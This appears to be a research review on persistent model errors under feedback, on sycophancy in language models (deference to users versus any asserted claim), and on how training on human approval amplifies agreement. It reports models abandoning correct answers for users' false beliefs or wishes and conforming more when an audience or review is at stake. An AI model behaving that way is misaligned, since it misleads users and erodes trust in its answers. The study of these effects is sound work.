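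Better explanations helped a great deal. On AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% accuracy after ten rounds with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. The content of feedback evidently matters more for a large model solving problems than it did for Gumaan's small models writing commands.

The target accuracy for full use of the feedback allows for questions where the feedback was poor. Even the best models still finished 15 to 25% below it on AIME and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. No model got more than 20% right when multiplying five-digit numbers in base 16.

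To find out why some mistakes survive correction, researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never got right, with and without extended reasoning. Depending on the task, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to the model not incorporating the feedback, and most of the rest to faulty feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of its labels. But "not incorporating the feedback" doesn't explain the failure, because the label would apply equally to a model that resists changing its answer, one that is confused and one that can't do the arithmetic.

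A model may have good reason to ignore feedback. In one example of resistance, Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. It chose wheat and cited Norman Borlaug's work. The feedback told it to look for the crop that breeders had targeted first but offered no fact that counted against wheat, and the model chose wheat again. Historians usually trace this revolution to Borlaug's work on wheat in Mexico, so wheat is at least a defensible answer.

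Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations and found no support for any of them:

- Overconfidence. On multiplication problems, the average probability of the tokens in a model's first answer predicted neither its final accuracy nor how much it improved.
- Familiarity. Llama 3.3 was no more resistant on questions about people and things with popular Wikipedia pages.
- Complexity. Problems that needed more steps of reasoning did not produce noticeably more resistance.
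- Stubborn questions. Different models got stuck on different questions.

The first result doesn't rule out overconfidence altogether. Token probabilities partly measure how sure a model is of its wording. The prompt also always included the model's earlier answers, so the experiment could not detect whether seeing them had an effect.

Jiang and colleagues tried to prevent repetition by having two Llama models generate 25 answers in each round and discarding any that the model had already given. Accuracy rose on both multiple-choice and open questions but stayed below the target. Just making the answers more random hardly helped, because the models then gave some of the vast number of other possible wrong answers. Some errors therefore persisted because the model kept repeating them, and others because it couldn't find a better answer.

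### Stronger models

In Gumaan's office experiment, larger models copied less than smaller ones in the same family, and exact repetition seems rare in some much stronger models. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to five attempts at programming problems, with feedback after each failure. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted the same program in 48% of its revisions and DeepSeek V3.2 in 6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

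The best models can now follow precise corrections almost perfectly when the task is simple. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write texts that met strict requirements, such as an exact number of words. A program listed every remaining violation, and the models had eight chances to revise. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, but Qwen3 1.7B succeeded in only 17.4%.

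Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 75.8% of cases and Qwen3 32B, which is four times as large, in 56.0%, so size alone did not explain the differences between models. The quality of the first drafts did not fully explain them either. When Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B revised drafts written by GLM-4 9B to meet a word count, Llama succeeded 85.4% of the time and GLM 8.3%. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the length unchanged when told to cut up to 10 words or add up to 20.

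Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, tested GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models on harder problems, with hints from a teacher that knew the solution. All four models still left many problems unsolved. Larger Gemini models generally used the hints better, and GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro even on a set of problems where the two began with almost the same accuracy.

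Training a model to use feedback can partly make up for its smaller size. Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on conversations with a teacher and rewarded it when it eventually reached the right answer. The trained model nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a difficult mathematics test. Ordinary training on single answers produced only a small improvement, and models without the new training tended to repeat their first answers. Some persistent error therefore comes from a lack of skill in using corrections rather than in the subject itself.

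Strong models can also misunderstand a correction that looks simple. In one of Yen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs who had to decline unrelated questions. When a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, the model answered, and the feedback was that it should have declined. GPT-5.2 answered the question in all five attempts and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to commissions. Gemini 3 Flash made the same mistake but added a refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

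Claude Opus 5.5 judged that, of 842 revisions from these tests, 22% addressed none of the feedback, 34% addressed some and 44% addressed all. But models may also fail to improve because the feedback is inadequate. On questions that required specialist knowledge, models told only that they had failed fixed 34.4% of the requirements they had missed, about as many as when they started over with no feedback (36.5%). With critiques from a model that knew the grading criteria, they fixed 73.8%.

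Long tasks remain a problem even for strong agents. With a full history, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated itself less than the other Gemini models that Chen and colleagues tested, but it did so 2.9 times as often when it had to rely on summaries. It failed 48% of the tasks in which it repeated a call and 12% of the others, although harder tasks may cause both repetition and failure.

Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3 agents to prefer the action that had eventually broken a loop over the one that had continued it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of tasks with a repeated call fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. In the 32-billion-parameter model, repetition fell from 38.5% to 12.9% and success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. A more capable model may make better use of the steps it saves by not repeating calls.

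Persistent errors become less common as models become more capable, but the improvement is uneven. The best models now rarely copy an earlier mistake exactly or fail to follow a simple correction, but errors still persist when problems are hard, requests are ambiguous or records are lost.

### Telling the causes apart

The model in the earlier example kept answering 381 to 23 × 17, even after the user asked it to add 340 and 51. If the model made the original error itself and repeats it reliably, a few changes to the conversation can show why the mistake persists.

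1. Ask for 340 + 51 in a new conversation. If the model gets it wrong, it lacks the ability to make the correction.
2. Ask the model which numbers the user wants it to add. If it doesn't know, it has misunderstood the feedback.
3. Replace "381" in the transcript with a note that the first attempt was wrong. If the model now answers 391, seeing the old answer caused the repetition. To find out how, restore "381" but attribute it to another student. Copying should continue, while choice-supportive bias should disappear.
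4. If the model still answers 381 when the old answer is hidden, ask how confident it is. An overconfident model will remain nearly sure of 381 after a correction that should have left it with almost no belief in it.

The causes can also occur together, as a partial version of the third test shows. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* took models that had started repeating a draft and removed their earlier drafts and feedback, leaving only the current ones. On the word-count task, Llama 3.1 8B became 42 percentage points more likely to write something new in its next revision, and GLM-4 9B 49 points. Their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 22% and 8%. The earlier conversation had helped to keep both models repeating themselves, but they still usually failed to meet the requirements after they stopped. Results on other tasks varied widely, and in one case removing the history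 made a model 61 points less likely to stop repeating itself.

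## Whether models defer to the user or to any claim they read

Kumaran and colleagues got models to abandon their answers by quoting another AI, in prompts where no user gave an opinion. This result is hard to explain by the usual account of sycophancy, that training on human ratings has taught models to seek the user's approval. Shapira and colleagues argue instead that factual sycophancy occurs because models give too much weight to assertions in their context in general, including a user's mistaken belief.

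Under the approval explanation, a model's answers depend on what would please the user, while under the other explanation they depend on what the context presents as true, whoever says it. Both predict that a model will switch to B when a user writes "I believe the answer is B", so ordinary tests of sycophancy can't distinguish them. To do so, researchers have to change who makes the claim or who will see the answer, or have the user state a wish instead of a belief.

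### The same false claim from different sources

Shapira and colleagues tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) with questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. They kept the questions a model answered correctly, then added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make the wrong option tempting, they chose the one that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated most plausible. The sentence attributed the answer to the user, to someone the user had talked to, to an expert, to a reference work such as a textbook, or to several independent sources that agreed. In another version of the test, the model called a lookup tool, which returned the wrong answer.

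The models followed false claims from every kind of source. They followed credible sources far more often than the user, and the user more often than the unnamed acquaintance. They followed the lookup tool especially often, but most models followed its claims nearly as often when the user merely reported them. The same patterns appeared when the model answered first and the user then asked "Are you sure?" and stated the claim.

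Shapira and colleagues also described a source as having been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models adopted its answer more often as this figure rose, as they should. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model is 80% sure of A and divides the other 20% evenly among the rest. A source whose errors are also evenly spread then names B. The odds of A against B start at 36 to 1. They fall to 16 to 1 if the source is right 20% of the time, to 4 to 1 if it is right 50% of the time, and to about 0.4 to 1 if it is right 90% of the time, so only the last source should change the model's answer. We can't tell whether the models in the study updated by the right amount without knowing their initial confidence.

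In a further test, the user and a more credible source, such as a professor, endorsed different wrong answers in the same prompt. When the models changed their answer, they switched to the credible source's answer more often than to the user's, in many cases by a large margin. A model that put the user's approval first should have done the opposite. However, the user's message reported the source's view, and a model could take that as a sign that the user would accept it.

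Credentials seem to matter less when users claim them for themselves. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models yielded to a user's bare opinion, and that the user's stated level of expertise made almost no difference. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) suggests this may be because models discount claims that any user could make, and because the stated levels described general competence rather than recognized positions. Its own prompts attributed answers to other people with medical ranks, from first-year student to board-certified physician, and it argues that models do defer more to people with greater authority of this kind.

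*When Truth Is Overridden* also compared a user who claimed advanced expertise with a third person who had the same expertise and opinion. According to *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), the first-person version produced more sycophancy. Models can therefore favor a more credible source over the user and still defer more to the user than to an equally credible third person.

### How much extra weight the user gets

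Atwell and colleagues designed BASIL to measure this advantage by attributing the same opinion either to the user or to a named person. The models they tested estimated the probability that a conversation would end in a certain way, that an action was moral, or that a behaviour was socially acceptable. In a neutral condition, the prompt gave a piece of evidence but no opinion. The change in the estimate between the neutral condition and the named person's opinion measures the effect of anyone's opinion, and the further change when the opinion is the user's measures the added effect of attributing it to the user. The table gives both effects in log-odds, for estimates that the models stated directly.

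| Model | Effect of a named person's opinion | Extra effect if the opinion is the user's | Total effect of the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The first two effects do not always add up exactly to the published total, but the extra effect of the user was statistically significant in all six models. This extra effect would raise a 50% estimate to 76% in Llama 3.2 1B, but only to 52% in Claude Haiku 4.5. The two Llama models deferred to the user and almost ignored the named person, as the approval explanation predicts. GPT-4o mini deferred to both nearly equally, which fits the other explanation better, so the same explanation may not hold for every model.

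The measured effect of the named person may be too low, because the neutral prompt differs from the other two in more than the missing opinion. It generally tells the model to suppose that the evidence is true, whereas the other prompts mention the evidence only as somebody's reason for a belief. A model might reasonably trust the evidence less in that form. Comparing the named person with the user avoids this problem.

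Atwell and colleagues then tested whether the user's opinion moved estimates further from Bayes' rule. On average it hardly did. The typical gap between a model's estimate and the one its own probabilities implied was about 30 percentage points without an opinion and 31 with the user's. But the effect depended on whether the model's estimate was initially too high or too low. When it was already too high and the user's opinion raised it further, the error grew by 3 points (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 21 points (Llama 3.2 3B). When it was too low and the opinion raised it, the error shrank by 9 to 36 points.

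Much of this result follows from arithmetic. Raising an estimate that is too high must increase the error, and raising one that is too low reduces the error unless the new estimate is too high by at least as much. Still, a test that measured only the average error would have missed most of the user's influence.

Both of BASIL's training methods reward estimates that agree with Bayes' rule, without using human ratings. The supervised method, described earlier, reduced the user's advantage in Llama 3.2 1B largely by making the model defer to the named person as well. The second method, a form of preference tuning, trains the model to prefer whichever of two candidate estimates is closer to Bayes' rule.

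Preference tuning cut the total effect of the user's opinion from 1.16 to 0.70, and the part specific to the user from 1.16 to 0.41. The named person's effect rose from about zero to 0.29, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When Atwell and colleagues asked for each estimate five times, the part specific to the user fell from 0.35 to 0.16, while the named person's effect barely changed, from 0.17 to 0.18. Both methods also brought estimates closer to Bayes' rule when the prompt contained no opinion. At least in this very small model, training could reduce the extra weight given to the user's opinion without a similar increase in deference to other people.

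### Agreement in ordinary language

Few users ask for a probability. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how far the support that models express in ordinary replies follows the user's apparent view. They wrote 32 prompts about each of 349 claims, ranging from sceptical to credulous, and collected replies from 18 models. Two other models judged each prompt and each reply by estimating what its author would consider a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if the claim is true. For each claim, the researchers then fitted the line

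log-odds of the model's expressed belief = baseline + β × log-odds of the user's apparent belief.

The score is the average β multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means the model's expressed belief does not move with the user's, and a score of 100 means it moves as far as the user's does.

In August 2026, the leading models' scores in conversation ranged from 1 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 16. If a model with a score of 28 expressed 40% belief in a claim to a user who seemed 20% sure of it, it would express 60% belief to a user who seemed 80% sure.

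All the scores were higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted. Claude Fable 5 rose to 19, GPT-5.6 Sol to 18, Gemini 3.7 Flash to 65 and GLM-5.2 to 70. For example, a doctor might say that a patient's symptoms clearly show no serious risk and ask for a report recommending discharge. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks in which the truth of the claim mattered, so a request for one-sided debating points would not count.

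This increase is hard to explain as a response to evidence. A model that treated the user's apparent belief only as information about the claim should give that belief about the same weight in a request for a report as in a question. The extra agreement looks more like accommodation, in which the model writes what the user asked for without challenging the premise. But a model could do this by following instructions, without any tendency to seek approval, and the prompts in the two groups also differed in other ways.

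The Pander Score has no third-party condition, so a positive score cannot show whether a model would follow anyone else's view equally far. Each judge flagged fewer than 2% of the prompts as containing new evidence, and the researchers dropped those, so the remaining prompts contained almost none. A model that never changed its mind would score zero, so a low score is not always good. The exact scores also depend on which of two models wrote the prompts. In conversation, every tested model scored between 8 and 22 points higher on prompts from one than on prompts from the other, although the ranking barely changed.

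### Who will see the answer

People usually flatter someone who can hear them, so Shapira and colleagues tested whether models defer more when the user will see the answer. They told models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both conditions, they told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted the models' answers by a similar amount in each.

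The researchers checked that the models had understood these instructions, because a model that ignored them would have produced the same result. They asked the models who would receive the answer and added a second task in which the better of two choices sometimes depended on whether the user would see it.

The audience does seem to matter when there is no correct answer. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from social psychology between informational influence, which is following others because they may know something, and normative influence, which is following them to gain acceptance or avoid conflict. The researchers told six models that they were in a meeting of 20 people voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. They gave each model a preference for one fruit and told it that a few colleagues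 preferred the other.

Four of the six models sided with their colleagues more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. Five did so more often when the vote would count in their performance review. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the public ballot but reacted strongly to the review. Five models also sided with their colleagues more often when those colleagues had seen the room.

The colleagues in this experiment were peers, and agreeing with them about fruit is hardly a mistake. The models also ran with little or no randomness, so the 120 repetitions of each prompt were far from independent. Even so, the results show that the expected audience can change a model's answer when accuracy is not at stake. In the private-grader test, the models were told that only accuracy counted, which may have removed the conditions under which an audience matters. The approval explanation may therefore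 fit praise and matters of taste better than it fits facts.

A model that trusts other people's judgments too much can seem to be yielding to social pressure, even when nothing in the experiment depends on acceptance. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models a private clue about a case, the opinions of one to three advisers, and the reliability of the clue and each adviser. When everything was 70% or 67% reliable, the models gave all the evidence too little weight. When everything was only 55% reliable, they gave the advisers more than 1.55 times the proper weight and their own clue 0.81 times. The paper calls this "normative-like", but the experiment did not vary who would see the answer. The bias was also small in absolute terms, since a weight of 1.55 amounts to treating an adviser who is right 55% of the time as one who is right 58% of the time.

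### Models that resist users also resist experts

If sycophancy comes from a general tendency to accept claims, models that defer less to users should also defer less to good sources. Shapira and colleagues tested this by giving models suggested answers to questions they had already answered. Half were questions the model had answered correctly, paired with a wrong suggestion, and the other half were questions it had answered incorrectly, paired with the right one. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When it came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5.

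Opus 5 does much better than Sonnet 5 on the usual measure of sycophancy. But half of the suggestions were correct, so even if every suggestion Opus 5 accepted from the reliable source was correct, it still rejected almost half of the correct ones from that source. It also distinguished less between the user and the reliable source than Sonnet 5 did, so much of its resistance to users seems to come from resistance to claims in general.

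This comparison alone does not show that one mechanism is responsible, because a model that is more confident in its first answers would resist every source more. Shapira and colleagues therefore changed the behaviour of individual models. Instructions that warned only about the user's claims reduced deference to reliable sources as well as to the user, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the four frontier models).

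### Removing the weights that support sycophancy

For stronger evidence of a shared mechanism, Shapira and colleagues searched for the weights that support factual sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in the versions trained as chatbots. They collected 512 examples per model in which it had yielded to a user who endorsed a wrong answer or doubted the right one. For each weight *w*, they estimated how much less likely these sycophantic answers would become if *w* were set to zero. The estimate is

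predicted change in loss = −*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*,

where the loss, ℓ, is the negative log-probability of the answer. A large positive value means that removing the weight should suppress the answer. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights among the rest to zero. Each model has billions of weights, so this removed about one in ten million.

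Llama yielded to the user on 38% of new questions, down from 57%, and Qwen on 29%, down from 51%. Yielding also became less common with new wording, and when the user pushed back or gave an argument. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model had almost no effect. Performance on most other tasks changed little, including one that required the models to learn the meaning of arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt.

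Removing the chosen weights weakened the models' response to reliable sources and correct suggestions, even though none of the examples used to choose those weights contained either. The table shows how much a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it supported, before and after the removal.

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User gives the correct answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
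| Reliable source gives the correct answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| User gives a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source gives a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |

In Llama, removing the weights reduced the effect of claims from reliable sources proportionally slightly more than that of the user's claims, which suggests that the weights did more than make the model defer to the user. The removal also cut Llama's response to correct answers by about half and its response to wrong ones by between 35% and 40%, so it weakened useful corrections more than harmful ones. Qwen's response fell more for wrong answers than for correct ones, and somewhat more for the user's claims than for those from reliable sources.

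Shapira and colleagues then repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinion in any example. Of the 1,000 weights chosen this way, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen were also among the original 1,000. A search based on recalling facts had only about 1% in common with the original set. Repeating the original search with different examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen, which is roughly the most to expect from any comparison. The two behaviours therefore rely on many of the same weights, but more than half of the weights the method could reliably find were not shared. Some of these may be specific to users.

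The shared weights might also have a simpler function than evaluating claims, such as copying an option just named in the prompt. The factual-recall comparison can't rule this out, because its questions named no options. But copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in half of the original examples the user cast doubt on the correct answer without naming an alternative.

Removing the weights did not consistently reduce other kinds of sycophancy. The share of overly positive feedback on users' mathematics, arguments and poems rose from 49% to 50% in Llama and from 42% to 48% in Qwen. Scores on ELEPHANT, the benchmark of social sycophancy, fell by less than two points. Accepting claims too readily may explain why a model endorses a user's false belief, but this experiment gives no reason to think it explains why a model overpraises weak work.

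### The case for approval-seeking

Users consistently have more influence than neutral third parties, which approval-seeking would directly explain. But in these experiments, the user often passed on the third party's answer without saying whether they agreed with it. A model could reasonably give such hearsay less weight than a belief the user holds after reading the question. Experiments with closely matched prompts, such as BASIL, are better evidence of approval-seeking, and in BASIL the user's extra influence was small in the two commercial models.

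One part of the weight-removal experiment provides better evidence. In it, users expressed only a wish, such as saying they would be pleased if a certain answer were correct. Llama gave up its correct answer 58% of the time, about as often as when users stated a belief. Qwen did so 74% of the time, compared with 51% for beliefs. A wish is not evidence about a fact, so a model whose only bias was giving too much weight to factual claims should have ignored it.

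Wishes also seem to work differently from arguments. When Shapira and colleagues told Llama to try not to be overly agreeable, it yielded to wishes only 4% of the time but still yielded to arguments 79% of the time, down from 90%. But removing the 1,000 weights reduced yielding to wishes in both models, so the two processes probably share some mechanisms.

The wishes do not prove that the models were seeking approval, since some read like instructions and every example that suggested an answer also drew attention to it. A simple check would be to attribute the same wish to somebody who will never see the model's answer. If a model yielded just as often to that person's wish, pleasing the user could not be the reason. The test would also be worth repeating on frontier models, because Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B are small and old.

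The strongest defense of the approval explanation is that training could have taught models a broad habit of adopting whatever a conversation asserts. If human raters preferred models that accepted corrections, this habit would have earned approval without the model having to distinguish users from other sources. The trained model would then defer to professors, tools and other AIs, even when no user was watching. Kumaran and colleagues suggested something similar about their AI adviser. Experiments that change the source or the audience can't refute this account of how the deference arose, because they only show what triggers it now.

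The habit could also have come from learning to predict text. A document that gives B as a textbook's answer usually goes on to treat B as correct, so learning to predict such documents could lead a base model to rely on claims in its context. Shapira and colleagues tested only models that had been through post-training, so both origins remain possible.

Running the source experiments on both base models and the chatbots made from them would help show whether training on human approval causes the deference. If this training created a general deference, the chatbots should follow false claims from every kind of source more often than their base models do. If it only made models defer more to users, the chatbots should differ from their base models mainly in how much more often they follow a user than an equally credible third party. If the base models already deferred as much as the chatbots,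 both to users and to other sources, then training on approval would have contributed little.

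## How training on human approval produces sycophancy

A learner with no bias in how it updates on feedback still becomes sycophantic if its raters favour agreement. Even a slight preference for agreement can change the model a lot if developers optimize hard for the raters' scores.

### What raters preferred

The best-known evidence about raters comes from an Anthropic paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024). It begins by showing that five chatbots from 2023 were sycophantic. They judged a poem or an argument more favourably when the user claimed to like it, and went along with users who named the wrong author of a famous poem. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions where a user challenged its correct answer.

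The five AI assistants tested in "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" had all learned from human feedback, so the researchers examined comparisons of answers by human raters that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more concise or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer, with the other features held equal. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, though raters also favoured truthful answers.

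Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and compared persuasive answers that agreed with the user against answers that corrected them. Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because the bare correction gave no explanation, while the agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also usually preferred the explained corrections, though less often for harder misconceptions.

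Optimizing for the reward model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the researchers generated up to 32 responses and kept the highest-scoring one, that response was less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated such mistakes more often, and its feedback on users' work became more biased towards what they wanted to hear.

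Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed. It is unclear how much of the sycophancy comes from learning to predict text. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), an early study found sycophancy in pretrained models, but a later test of OpenAI's base models did not reproduce the result.

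### How optimization amplifies a preference

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues (a different team from the one that compared claims from different sources) work out when optimization increases agreement with false beliefs. They assume that developers want as much reward as possible but also want the model to stay close to its starting version. The ideal solution to this problem is

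new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β is the strength of the optimization. Each answer's probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. Agreement earns a reward of 1.0, correction earns 0.5, and β is 2. Each probability is multiplied by e^(β × reward), which is e², or 7.39, for agreement and e¹, or 2.72, for correction. The results are 0.30 × 7.39 = 2.22 and 0.70 × 2.72 = 1.90, so the model now agrees 2.22 / (2.22 + 1.90), or about 54%, of the time.

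The same calculation is simpler in odds. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × reward gap), where the reward gap is the reward for agreement minus the reward for correction. Only this gap matters, so rewards of 0.25 for agreement and −0.25 for correction would also raise agreement from 30% to 54%, even though correction is now penalized. Some real algorithms treat rewards and penalties unequally, but this amplification happens even when they are treated equally.

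In the earlier example of an even-handed learner, agreement kept rising throughout training, but here it stops at a level that depends on β, because the model has to stay close to its starting version. Doubling β to 4 would raise agreement to 76%. With a β of 2, a model that initially agreed with the false belief only 1% of the time would reach just 2.7%. A model that never agreed would still never agree, so the formula explains how sycophancy grows in training but not how it first appears.

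Real rewards also vary among the answers that agree and among those that correct. The general result is

change in agreement = Cov(agreement, e^(β × reward)) / average of e^(β × reward),

where agreement is 1 or 0 and both quantities are calculated over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(β × reward) than correcting ones. In the example it is 0.30 × 0.70 × (7.39 − 2.72), or 0.98. Dividing by the average, 4.12, gives 0.24, the rise from 30% to 54%.

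When optimization is weak, agreement rises if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. When it is strong, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction earns 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, earns 3. Corrections have the higher average reward, so with a β of 0.5, agreement falls from 30% to 26%. With a β of 2, it rises from 30% to 71%, because the charming answers become much more common. The same reward model can therefore reduce sycophancy under light optimization and increase it under heavy optimization. This may be one reason Sharma and colleagues got different results from selecting answers and from reinforcement learning.

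### Where the reward gap comes from

Reward models commonly learn from comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, which treats the first answer's reward minus the second's as the log-odds that raters prefer the first to the second. The reward gap of 0.5 in the example means raters choose agreement over correction 62% of the time.

Even a weaker preference can greatly increase agreement. If raters chose agreement 56% of the time, about the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature, the reward gap would be 0.24. Agreement would then rise from 30% to 41% with a β of 2, and to 83% with a β of 10.

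Shapira and colleagues show that, if raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward gap is positive exactly when the average log-odds of preferring agreement are positive. Raters can choose agreement more than half the time without meeting this condition. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so weak optimization would slightly reduce agreement. If raters' choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, a bias towards agreement that is large compared with the model's errors still guarantees a positive gap.

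The relevant bias is towards whatever the user believes. Raters could prefer responses that agree with the user whether the user supports a policy or opposes it, so including equal numbers of supporters and opponents would not remove the bias.

More recent evidence challenges the idea that raters generally prefer agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human comparisons, including 32,891 pairs from annotators in five countries. Raters' preference for validating answers depended on what the user claimed and whether the claim was valid. They often preferred validation when it was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly.

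Even raters like these could produce a sycophantic model. *From Preference Data to Personalization* points out that if a dataset contains many valid claims, a model may learn a general association between agreement and reward. Suppose 80% of users' claims are true and raters always choose the accurate answer. A reward model that can't tell true claims from false ones learns only that raters prefer agreement 80% of the time, so it scores agreement 1.39 higher than disagreement. With a β of 2, agreement with false claims would rise from 30% to 87%. The raters have no bias towards agreement and the algorithm weighs rewards evenly, so the error comes from the reward model's inability to tell which claims are true.

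Shapira and colleagues excluded this case by assuming unlimited data and a reward model that can represent any preference. Sharma and colleagues partly allowed for it by treating truthfulness as a separate feature in their analysis, but GPT-4 judged which answers were truthful. Where it was wrong, a preference for true answers could have looked like a preference for agreement.

### A penalty that stops the amplification

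Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. Whenever the user's claim is false, developers subtract a penalty, λ, from the reward for agreeing:

λ = (1/β) × log(average of e^(β × reward) for agreement / average of e^(β × reward) for correction).

If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the first example, λ is ½ × log(7.39 / 2.72), which is 0.5. The reward for agreement is then 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as for correction, and agreement's share stays at 30%. The model trained with this penalty is closer to the one ordinary training would have produced than any other model that agrees no more often than the starting model.

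The penalty only prevents an increase, so a model that was sycophantic before this stage would be just as sycophantic afterwards. In the example with the charming answers, λ would have to be 0.86 at a β of 2, even though agreement had the lower average reward. Developers who looked only at averages would have decided they didn't need a penalty.

To apply the penalty, developers must know that the user's claim is false and detect agreement reliably. Agreement is hard to detect when a model endorses a claim indirectly, such as by mentioning only the facts that support it. A model trained against an imperfect detector may also learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty mathematically but did not train a model with it.

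### Reward gaps in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement, using prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and tentatively suggests that it can. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. Three open reward models then scored all the answers.

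The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and on a slightly larger share when the user challenged the model's first answer. The share was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. Because the reward favoured correction on most prompts, a developer who looked only at the overall average might have missed the problem.

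The researchers then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-*N* selection, applies more optimization as the number of answers, *N*, grows. If a model agrees 30% of the time and agreeing answers always score highest, the chance of selecting one is 76% with four answers. In practice, the scores of agreeing and other answers overlap, so the effect should be weaker. As predicted, larger values of *N* made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward gap favoured agreement and less common where it favoured correction.

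The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. This comparison is weaker evidence for the theory, because the researchers used an existing model, and its training rewards may have differed from the ones they measured.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, audited five reward models, including some of the best available. They used only questions where the model scored the correct option highest when the user made no suggestion. They then added a user suggestion and recorded how often the model favoured the suggested answer.

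| Reward model | Favoured the user's wrong answer | Favoured the user's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

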